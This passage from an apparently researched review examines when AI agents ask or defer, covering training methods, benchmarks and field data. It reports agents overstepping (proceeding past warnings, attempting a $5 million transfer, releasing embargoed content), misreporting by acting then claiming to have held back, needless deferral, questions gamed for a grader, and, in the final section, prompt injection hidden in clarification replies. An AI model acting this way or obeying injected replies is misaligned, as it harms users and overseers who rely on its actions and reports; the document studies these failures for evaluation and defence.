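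Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace compliance bias, the incentive to proceed without good grounds, to training. Human raters tend to prefer confident replies that complete the task, and models trained on those ratings become sycophantic, giving users what they seem to want even when it is wrong. The same tendency could lead an agent to choose actions that please the user. They also note that companies track completed tasks and the number of turns, and an agent that stops to ask questions looks worse on these measures.

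The link between sycophancy and unsafe actions is plausible, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that it has not been studied enough. In their trial, the Claude models mostly erred by holding back, so training does not always push agents towards acting. Another possible cause, mentioned by Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, is that raters often judge one reply at a time, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it would have led to.

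### What developers write down

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the behaviour Anthropic trains its models towards. As of May 2026, it says Claude should work from the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more than necessary during simple agentic tasks.

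OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand those intentions. The release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also mentions revised guidance on controlling side effects and telling users about them.

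Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec directly covered asking the user questions. One from early 2025 included a guideline to state assumptions and ask when appropriate, which Mowshowitz lists among the defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate.

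In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in practice. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. That would be a serious fault in guidance on when to ask, because the difficult cases are mostly borderline ones.

The companies differ more over what a model should do when a rule blocks its task. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, is the strictest. Under it, the model must fail the task rather than work around the rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to help with part of a task, provided that it is open about what it is leaving out. For example, if Claude can't find a proper fix for code that fails its tests, it should tell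 the user instead of writing code that merely passes them. OpenAI ranks instructions, so developers and users can direct the model only within the company's own limits.

Phrases like "genuine ambiguity" and "as appropriate" don't specify how sure a model should be before it proceeds on an assumption. Training has to set that threshold, and trained models can fall short of the written aims. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

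### Learning from good examples

The simplest method is imitation. The developer collects conversations in which an assistant asks at the right moments, then trains the model to make the assistant's messages more probable.

Two studies that trained models to ask clarifying questions got opposite results. One, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), trained a small language model on about 1,300 conversations that included such questions. The model became better at answering questions about financial tables but never asked a clarifying question, even when the request was ambiguous.

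Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a game based on shopping conversations. A customer asks a question such as "What size is that jacket?" and the model has to work out which object the customer means. The model sees a list of possible objects and can ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position. Before training, it asked in 52% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 74% of the cases that needed one. Most of its questions were offers of help, such as adding an item to the cart.

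Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained a model to imitate a program that knew the right object and always asked about the detail that best narrowed the list of possible objects. Few of the real conversations needed several questions, so they generated 18,600 more conversations that needed one to three questions each. After training, the model asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones. It stopped after the right number of questions 98% of the time.

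The game was probably easier to learn. When a request was clear, the list contained only one object, so the model could tell from the list whether to ask. A model reading a financial table had to notice that a question about "the amount" could refer to either of two years.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a module called AgentAsk to query messages passed between agents, argue that imitation "cannot learn when not to ask". The shopping game is a narrow counterexample. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that imitation also treats every departure from the example as equally bad. An unnecessary question counts the same as a wrong answer, so the model doesn't learn which mistake is worse.

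### Putting a price on each question

Reinforcement learning can take these downsides into account. The model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In the shopping game, the model gains one point for choosing the right object, loses one for choosing the wrong object, and loses 0.1 for each question. If two jackets remain, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that settles the matter scores 0.9. With this scoring, the model should ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

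GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose one attempt guesses correctly (a reward of 1), another guesses wrongly (−1), a third asks one useful question and answers correctly (0.9), and a fourth does the same but also asks a redundant question (0.8). The average is 0.425, and the correct guess exceeds it by the most, so this group reinforces that guess more than either attempt that asked. Training favors asking over guessing only across many groups, as wrong guesses accumulate. GRPO also spreads credit evenly over an attempt, so the redundant question gets as much credit as the useful one in the same attempt.

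Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained the imitation-trained model further with either GRPO or ArCHer, which adds a second component that estimates the value of each message. They also tested their own method, BACE, which leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged. At each turn, the model writes both a question and an answer, and a small add-on trained with reinforcement learning chooses between them. The table shows how often each method asked the right number of questions and then named the right object.

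| Training method | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86% | 48% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 66% | 25% |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 62% | 20% |
| Imitation, then BACE | 85% | 56% |

The two standard methods made the model worse at timing its questions. When ArCHer got the timing wrong, it mostly answered too early, usually by one question. In one of GRPO's five training runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through. BACE roughly matched imitation, leading by only four of 48 conversations in the last column.

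This does not show that imitation is better in general. The reinforcement learning runs used only the real conversations, very few of which needed three questions, so the models got little training on the harder cases. Imitation also depended on a program that supplied the right move at every step. Developers rarely have such a program, and reinforcement learning needs only a score for the outcome. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy left out the generated examples, imitation alone scored an average of 0.908 points, and adding BACE raised this to 0.945.

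BACE's success also depends heavily on the game. Its prompt lists the objects that remain possible, a list that an agent wouldn't have if it had to work out for itself what a user might mean. In over 99% of its decisions, BACE followed the rule of asking while more than one object was left, which ordinary software could do without any training.

A fixed penalty per question is also a problem because it teaches the model only one balance between questions and mistakes. An agent trained to ask whenever its confidence is below 95% would ask too rarely before deleting a database and too often before changing a font. SGP, a 2025 method by Berant and colleagues, has an adjustable penalty per question, and Li and colleagues use it for comparison.

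### Rewarding questions that help

A correct final answer does not show whether a question helped, since the model might have guessed correctly without it. Li and colleagues therefore score the question itself in their method, CIGAsk. They measure how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer:

$$G = \log P(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P(y^* \mid h)$$

Here $y^*$ is the right answer, $h$ is the conversation up to and including the question, and $u$ is the user's reply. The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays unchanged during training.

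In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. If the model asked which period the user meant, and the reply raised the probability of the right figure from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain would be log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. An untrained model instead asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, which would leave the probability about the same, so the gain would be near zero.

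The gain can grade only the questions a model asks, so it can't penalise a model for staying silent. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus, $b$:

$$\text{reward} = F + 0.3\,G + b$$

$F$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the final answer overlaps with the right one. The bonus is 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous request, 0 if it answers a clear request directly, and −0.3 if it asks about a clear request or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. In the example, asking the useful question and then answering correctly earns 1 + 0.33 + 0.3 = 1.63, while a lucky guess earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Training then rescales these terms, but the guess no longer gets the same credit as an answer the model has checked.

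Li and colleagues tested each part on 1,952 requests about financial tables:

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, free to ask | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and gain | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and bonus | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

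The bonus did most to teach the model when to ask, while the gain made its questions more useful. Without the gain, a smaller version of the model asked questions about as often, but its answers after asking were almost always wrong.

The full method still asks too often. Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so if a model asks about 87% of those and 26% of the rest, roughly three in five of its questions go to users whose requests were already clear. The bonus also requires someone to label every training request as ambiguous or clear. People often disagree about such labels, as the three students did on about half of Pochampally's scenarios.

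Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to agents that use tools. They trained a separate model, called a clarifier, that follows a customer-service agent's work and can put questions to the user. Its reward is the rise in the average log-probability of each token in a written description of the user's goal. If it doesn't ask, its reward is zero. They trained it on shop tasks and then tested it on new shop tasks and on airline tasks:

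| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Times used per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on an AI judge's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The information-gain reward led to fewer questions and was the only reward that helped on the airline tasks. There were only 50 of those tasks, so a gain of three percentage points is one or two tasks. The clarifier raised success by an average of 3.7 points across five agents.

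Deng and colleagues compute the probabilities with the model they are training, so that the reward reflects that model's uncertainty. When Li and colleagues tried this in CIGAsk, which normally uses an unchanged copy of the model, the answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.61 and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. They suspect that the reward drifts as the model changes, but Deng and colleagues' results show that the approach can work in another setting.

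### Questions that please the grader

A model may also learn to write questions that score well without helping the user. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for putting its reasoning and question in the right format, and for asking a question that an AI judge rates highly on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The model receives no reward for completing the task, yet its success rate on simulated bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%.

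This may be consistent with Deng and colleagues' airline results, even though training on a judge's ratings did harm there. Acikgoz and colleagues built their training conversations from the same collection as their test, and Deng and colleagues' judge-trained clarifier also improved on the kind of task it was trained on. The judge may reward questions that suit one kind of task without teaching the model to recognise what is missing in another.

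Neither part of the SpeakRL reward penalizes unnecessary questions. A response without a question can earn only partial credit for its format, which could encourage a model to ask when it doesn't need to.

AgentAsk's reward has a similar gap. It gives a point when no further clarification is needed after a question, so it could reward a question about a message that was already clear. The module loses points for repeated questions, but not for the first one. A separate reward for the final result may limit this, since pointless questions don't improve that result.

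In Li and colleagues' tests, the model sometimes wrote a question and then made up the user's reply, or restated the request without asking anything. Removing the bonus for asking at the right time roughly doubled the rate of these failures.

### Users who always know the answer

These methods need thousands of conversations, so developers usually replace the user with a script or another language model. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and gave it a description of what the user really wanted. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a script that always gave the correct detail. Training this way doesn't teach a model that a reply might be wrong, or that the user might not know the answer.

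Deng and colleagues found that a clarifier can earn a high reward without learning to ask good questions if the simulated user reveals the whole goal in response to a vague one. They therefore used a simulated user that gives out information only when the question is specific and relevant. Real people are less consistent, since some will volunteer everything when first asked and others will ignore even a precise question.

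Simulated users don't get tired, but people become less attentive as prompts accumulate. A fixed penalty of 0.1 per question doesn't reflect this. A more realistic simulation would increase the penalty for later questions and make the answers less reliable. It could also include users who say "you decide", so that the model learns when to choose a sensible default and when to stop.

### Carrying the skill over to new tasks

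CIGAsk worked on three collections of questions, but Li and colleagues retrained the model for each. The results therefore show that the training method works on different collections, but not that a trained model knows when to ask in a new field. They also tested one trained model on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not seen. It asked for clarification on 6% of one set and 9% of the other and answered about as accurately as before, so the training had not made it ask about everything. Neither set labeled which questions were ambiguous, so the test could not show whether the model asked about the right ones.

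The evidence also comes from small models. Li and colleagues trained models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Khebour and Krishnaswamy used one with seven billion, and Deng and colleagues used one with 1.7 billion in their main comparison. Larger models may need less help to spot an ambiguity, or may be better at exploiting a flawed reward.

Training a model on a narrow rule can also affect its behaviour well beyond the cases the rule was meant for. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping the person. A model trained to ask before every action could similarly learn to use questions to avoid responsibility. Partly because of this risk, they generally prefer explaining the purpose of a behaviour to imposing unexplained rules, although they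 favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe.

Agents most lack practice at asking before an irreversible step. Questions about tables and jackets don't provide it, because a wrong answer changes nothing outside the conversation. Deng and colleagues' agents do use tools, but their clarifier can ask a question only after a tool call has returned a result. That is early enough when a search fails because a detail is missing, but the flight agent would be able to ask about the window seat only after the original booking was gone.

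## How well current systems defer

Tests of deferral can reward the wrong behaviour, just as training can. If every task in a test calls for holding back, an agent that refuses everything gets full marks. Tests can avoid this by pairing each task the agent should do with a similar one it should decline or ask about, and giving credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses then scores zero.

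A test that includes both kinds of task can still mislead if it doesn't score them in pairs. Pochampally showed this in October 2026 with a three-line rule that searched each scenario for 15 phrases suggesting missing information and 14 words suggesting risk. The rule matched the human annotators' majority label on 69% of scenarios, beating eight of ten language models. The scenarios included 48 pairs that differed in one important detail, such as whether a deletion was permanent. The rule changed its decision in only nine of these pairs (19%), while the models' decisions shifted in the intended direction in 46% to 71%. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so comparing its score with the models' isn't fair, but an agent could also score well by matching words without responding to the important details.

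### Acting and holding back

AgentAbstain, the benchmark that includes the flight-booking task, consists of pairs of tasks, one that the agent should do and one that it should not. Language models wrote the tasks, turning the first into the second by changing one thing in the instruction, the data or the tools. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94%, 96% and 98% of them, respectively, as well designed.

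To pass the version that called for deferral, an agent had to avoid the critical action and refuse, ask or flag the problem in its final message. On average, the 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those that called for deferral. They passed both versions in a pair 45.7% of the time on average, and the best model did so 59.5% of the time.

| Model | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should defer | Both right | Deferred needlessly |
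|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 53% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 70% | 50% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 40% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 45% | 33% | 15% |

The last column, derived from Liu and colleagues' published statistics, shows the share of tasks on which a model declined or asked when it should have gone ahead. These needless deferrals account for most of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to do.

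Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro are nearly tied for the top score, at 59.4% and 59.5%. Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have done, while Opus held back more often when it should have. Opus was the only model that did better at deferring than at acting. Of the pairs that only one of these two models passed, Gemini passed 35 and Opus passed 36.

Two things could produce such a contrast: how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart, and how readily it defers. Let $H$ be the share of tasks on which it rightly defers and $F$ the share on which it defers needlessly. The function $z$ converts each share to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

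$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the tasks better, and a positive $c$ means that it leans towards acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an $H$ of about 68% and an $F$ of about 5.6%, which gives $d' = 2.06$ and $c = 0.56$. Opus has an $H$ of about 80% and an $F$ of about 19%, which gives $d' = 1.73$ and $c = 0.01$. Opus was therefore almost neutral between acting and deferring, while Gemini had a higher threshold for deferring. Gemini may also be better at telling the tasks apart, but the margins of error overlap.

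Being good at tasks did not make a model good at deferring. A model that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to defer on the paired version, where it should have. Some developers' newer models were better at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 21 percentage points more of the deferral tasks than Gemini 3 Flash and was almost equally successful at acting, although it is also the larger model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more willing to act than its predecessor but hardly better at telling when to act and when to defer.

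Small differences in the ranking mean little because each model tried each task once, and the margin of error on a paired score is about 5.5 points either way. When GPT-5.5 repeated the whole test twice, its score stayed between 52.6% and 55.1%, though its result changed on 16% of the deferral tasks. The software around the model also affects the score. In a different agent program, OpenClaw, Opus passed 92% of the deferral tasks and 70% of the others, which raised its paired score to 64%.

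### The problems that agents miss

The 17 models did much better on some of the eight reasons for deferring than on others. The table gives the average share of pairs they got right for each reason, with an example from Liu and colleagues.

| Reason to defer | Example | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Contradictory instructions | The user is travelling to Paris and wants a flight leaving Paris that day | 33% |
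| High stakes without clear justification | "Post my salary details to the company Slack channel" | 36% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Missing detail | The user wants a patient's record sent but doesn't name the patient | 51% |
| Risk that emerges during the task | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |
| Failure of an essential tool | The third tool in a four-step process always returns an error | 56% |
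| No suitable tool | The tools can read a file format but cannot write it | 67% |

Models did best when a tool was missing or broken, perhaps because the obstacle is hard to overlook. An agent can only discover that a meeting time is wrong by comparing two sources, and nothing prevents it from going ahead without checking. In the task pairs about contradictory instructions, models passed 90% of the tasks they should have completed but only 41% of those that called for deferral. The timing of the problem mattered less, since the easiest and several of the hardest reasons to defer were all apparent before the agent acted.

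Some of these examples are debatable. A traveller could fly into Paris in the morning and leave that evening, and someone who asks to post their own salary may mean it. In such cases, the benchmark might mark an agent wrong for acting on a reasonable interpretation.

### Warnings that fail to stop the agent

Three of the reasons to defer appear only once work has started. For these, Liu and colleagues identified when the warning first appeared in a tool's output. Agents deferred correctly in 62.6% of these runs. In 27.6%, they went ahead after the warning appeared, which accounts for 74% of the failures. They never reached the warning in 8.6% of runs, and acted before they could have seen it in 1.2%.

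Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to comply with warnings they are aware of. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a warning can appear in a tool's output without the model recognising its importance. But some agents clearly did recognise the warnings. For example, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

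*Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when prompted, yet answer it instead of asking what the user means. Giving them retrieved documents made this worse, so an agent that searches before it answers may become less likely to ask.

Agents also did not appear to be more careful when a task would change something. About half of the AgentAbstain pairs involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, while the rest needed only a report. On the versions that called for deferral, models declined or asked in 63% of the tasks that involved such an action and 62% of those that needed only a report.

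Across the tasks that called for deferral, agents succeeded in 59.9% of runs. They went ahead without objection in 19.7%, and in 17.8% they avoided the critical action but never told the user why. In the other 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then wrote as though they had held back. Liu and colleagues call this false assurance, though the category also includes agents that noticed the problem only after acting, like the one that cancelled the flight. These cases made up about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that would change something, and 9% of GPT-5.2's.

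In the most alarming case, three models called a bank transfer tool to send $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

### Newer models and written rules

The models tested in AgentAbstain have since been replaced. Pochampally's October 2026 tests included newer ones, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models first judged whether an agent should take a proposed action, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Then they received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with tools to carry them out and an explicit option to ask the user.

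Every model asked less often when it had to do the task than when it only had to judge what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. The task version also did not mention permission or show the proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a developer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do could greatly overestimate how often it will check with its user.

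GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6, would have gone ahead in 55% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 25% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each of the ten models held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most annotators would have acted. The three annotators often disagreed with one another, so some of these apparent errors are differences of opinion.

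Asking the same question in a different way also changed how often the models chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B but by at most 4.2 points for Opus 4.8.

Written rules removed most of the difficulty of deciding when to ask. When a policy specified which actions needed approval, the three models Pochampally tested were right 97% to 100% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. This supports fixed approval rules for cases a developer can anticipate, but it is little evidence about how models handle ambiguous requests that no rule settles.

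### Asking for help during a task

Agents may hold back at the right time but ask a question that doesn't help. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) tested both the timing and the usefulness of agents' questions on 150 coding tasks and 150 database queries. The researchers removed or obscured information to leave three to five gaps in each task. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick".

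The agent could ask questions of a simulated person, who supplied the missing information if the question addressed one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Most gaps became apparent only as the agent explored. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions before looking at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 63% to 11%.

The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision $P$, the share of questions that addressed a gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

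$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Asking about everything therefore scores badly, as does asking nothing. The table also gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

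| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Database Ask-F1 | Coding, full information | Coding, had to ask | Coding Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 19% | 72% | 3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 29% | 64% | 2% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 53% | 88% | 7% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 28% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates how many gaps the models missed, because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Even so, no model found more than 39% of the gaps in the coding tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps with common practice because they know so much about programming.

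The two GPT models rarely asked questions and mostly failed by acting on mistaken beliefs. Claude was better at noticing that it was stuck, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged this in its reasoning and submitted an answer anyway. Only 28% of its questions in the coding tasks addressed a gap. Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 on these tasks but solved the most of them, because needless questions lower that score without making a task fail.

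Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, using a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model improved on new tasks of the same kind. Training on database queries also improved its coding results, and vice versa. This is better evidence of a general skill than the training studies on tables and shopping provide, although each field had only 30 test tasks.

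Search agents have a related problem, because another search can look like progress. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (June 2026), Tao, Deng and colleagues tested eleven models on DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities or factual errors. For example, a description might fit several people or films, and choosing the wrong one would derail every later step. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% correctly, but 81.0% once the researchers removed the ambiguities.

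Agents' success varied widely with how they handled an ambiguity. Those that searched and then asked the user got past it 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed early and 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed. The last group may have faced harder ambiguities, and the simulated user always had a decisive clue, which a real user might not. But repeated searching often finds several candidates, and more searching cannot reveal which one the user meant.

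Reminding the agents that questions might be ambiguous improved their detection of ambiguity more than their final answers. The F1 score for detecting ambiguity, averaged over ten models, rose from 45% to 65%, while the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Noticing an ambiguity and asking well about it were also separate skills. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of its questions got it past the obstacle. MiniMax-M2.7 asked about nine times as often, and 60.7% of its questions succeeded.

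An earlier benchmark, *InteractComp* (2025), found that search agents had improved at searching over 15 months but not at interacting. The best model answered 13.7% of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 71.5% when it had the full context. Forcing models to interact raised their scores sharply, which shows that they could use answers but seldom asked for them.

### When Claude Code stops in ordinary use

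Field data comes from real situations rather than the invented ones in benchmarks, but it lacks known right answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

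Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for these stops. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords, tokens or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Approvals and vague requests receive much of the attention in benchmarks but account for only about a quarter of the stops. Many of the others concern choices that come up during the work, where several approaches may be acceptable and the choice depends on the user's preference. A benchmark with one right answer for each missing piece of information is of little use for measuring how well systems handle those choices.

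Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary. Features such as planning mode, which presents a plan for approval, may also affect how often it stops. Nobody labelled the points in each session where Claude should have asked, so we can't tell from the data how many it missed. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and some of those users were probably filling gaps that Claude should have asked about.

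An agent's ability to stop on its own matters more as users approve fewer of its actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, but they could interrupt only if they were watching.

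### The price of deferring too much

The benefit of getting an answer can far outweigh the interruption, as it did for GPT-6-Astra, a newer model than any in the benchmarks above, in Zhang and colleagues' telephone-support tests. But asking more questions does not always help. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (November 2026), a strategy that relied heavily on clarification reduced wrong assumptions on one set of ambiguous questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. It also lengthened conversations from an average of 1.9 turns to 4.2, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Many of its clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant.

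Instructions can make an agent less likely to act when it should defer, but more likely to defer needlessly. Liu and colleagues told agents to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, to take care with irreversible actions, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's paired score from 40.1% to 62.9%, above the best score in the main test, but its rate of needless deferrals also rose, from 5.4% to 11.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's paired score rose from 36.9% to 58.2%. Opus 4.7, which already deferred readily, became too cautious. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing all eight kinds of problem in the test, so a developer without that knowledge should expect a smaller gain.

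Paired tests also understate how much needless deferral disrupts work in practice, because half of their tasks call for deferral. Suppose only 50 of an agent's 1,000 tasks do, and the rates in AgentAbstain still apply. Opus 4.7 would rightly defer on about 40 of the 50 and needlessly on about 181 of the other 950. Gemini 3.1 Pro would rightly defer on 34 and needlessly on 53. Opus would prevent six more mistakes but cause 128 more interruptions. If each interruption took five minutes, Opus would save time overall only if a mistake took more than about 107 minutes to repair, so it would suit an agent that deletes databases but not one that formats documents.

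## How outsiders can exploit a system that asks or stops

When the flight agent asks about the window seat, it assumes the reply comes from the traveller and contains only an answer. Most tests of deferral rest on the same assumption. But an outsider could hide instructions in the reply, or plant a false warning that makes the agent stop needlessly.

### Attacks through the reply

An agent that has asked a question needs the reply to continue, so it has a reason to take whatever the reply contains seriously. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether this makes prompt injection more effective. Its benchmark has 728 scenarios in office work, messaging, travel and banking. Each combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, such as obtaining a list of the user's scheduled payments.

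In the normal version of a scenario, the user's request is complete and the agent finds the hostile instruction in a tool's output, such as an email. In the other main version, the request lacks one detail that the agent cannot look up. For example, the user asks about their next class instead of their next yoga class. The agent asks which class they mean, and the reply contains both the answer and the hostile instruction.

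The attack could work better in the second version because the agent trusts replies, or because having to ask puts it in a more receptive state. To separate these explanations, Sehwag and colleagues added a version in which the agent asks a question but meets the hostile instruction in an ordinary tool's output. The total change in the attack's success rate is then

$$(\text{tool, after asking} - \text{tool, normal work}) + (\text{reply} - \text{tool, after asking})$$

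The table gives success rates for the two main versions, followed by two effects in brackets, measured in percentage points. The first is the effect of the waiting state, and the second is the effect of the reply channel.

| Model | Normal work | In the reply | Waiting state | Reply channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | +0.2 | +4.7 |
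| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | +2.3 | +20.6 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | +5.0 | +28.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 42.2% | −2.5 | +27.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | −4.6 | +50.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 63.2% | −7.8 | +26.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | −16.1 | +26.3 |

The reply channel accounts for almost all of the increase. Waiting for an answer made the Gemini models slightly more vulnerable to attacks through tools and several others less vulnerable. The two effects do not add up exactly to the difference between the success rates because they cover only the scenarios in which a model asked, which were 54% to 81% of the total. On matched scenarios, for example, Kimi's increase was 46 points rather than 52.

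Wording may explain part of the channel effect. A language model wrote each hostile reply to fit the agent's question, so the instruction may have blended in better than it did in a tool's output.

*When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026), a summary from Scale, which made the benchmark, describes Claude Opus 4.7 as the only model that stayed robust in both settings. That is true only when the reply arrives as the output of a tool for asking questions. When the same kind of reply arrived as an ordinary user message, Opus carried out the attacker's goal 58.3% of the time, and the other models did so 47.8% to 90.6% of the time. Agents are supposed to follow their users, so obeying such a message isn't clearly a mistake. But a developer who delivers replies as user messages can't rely on the 2.2% figure.

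The user may not notice a successful attack. Agents often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user would get the right time for the yoga class and no sign that anything else had happened. A test that checked only whether the agent finished the user's task would count the run as a success.

### What the benchmark leaves out

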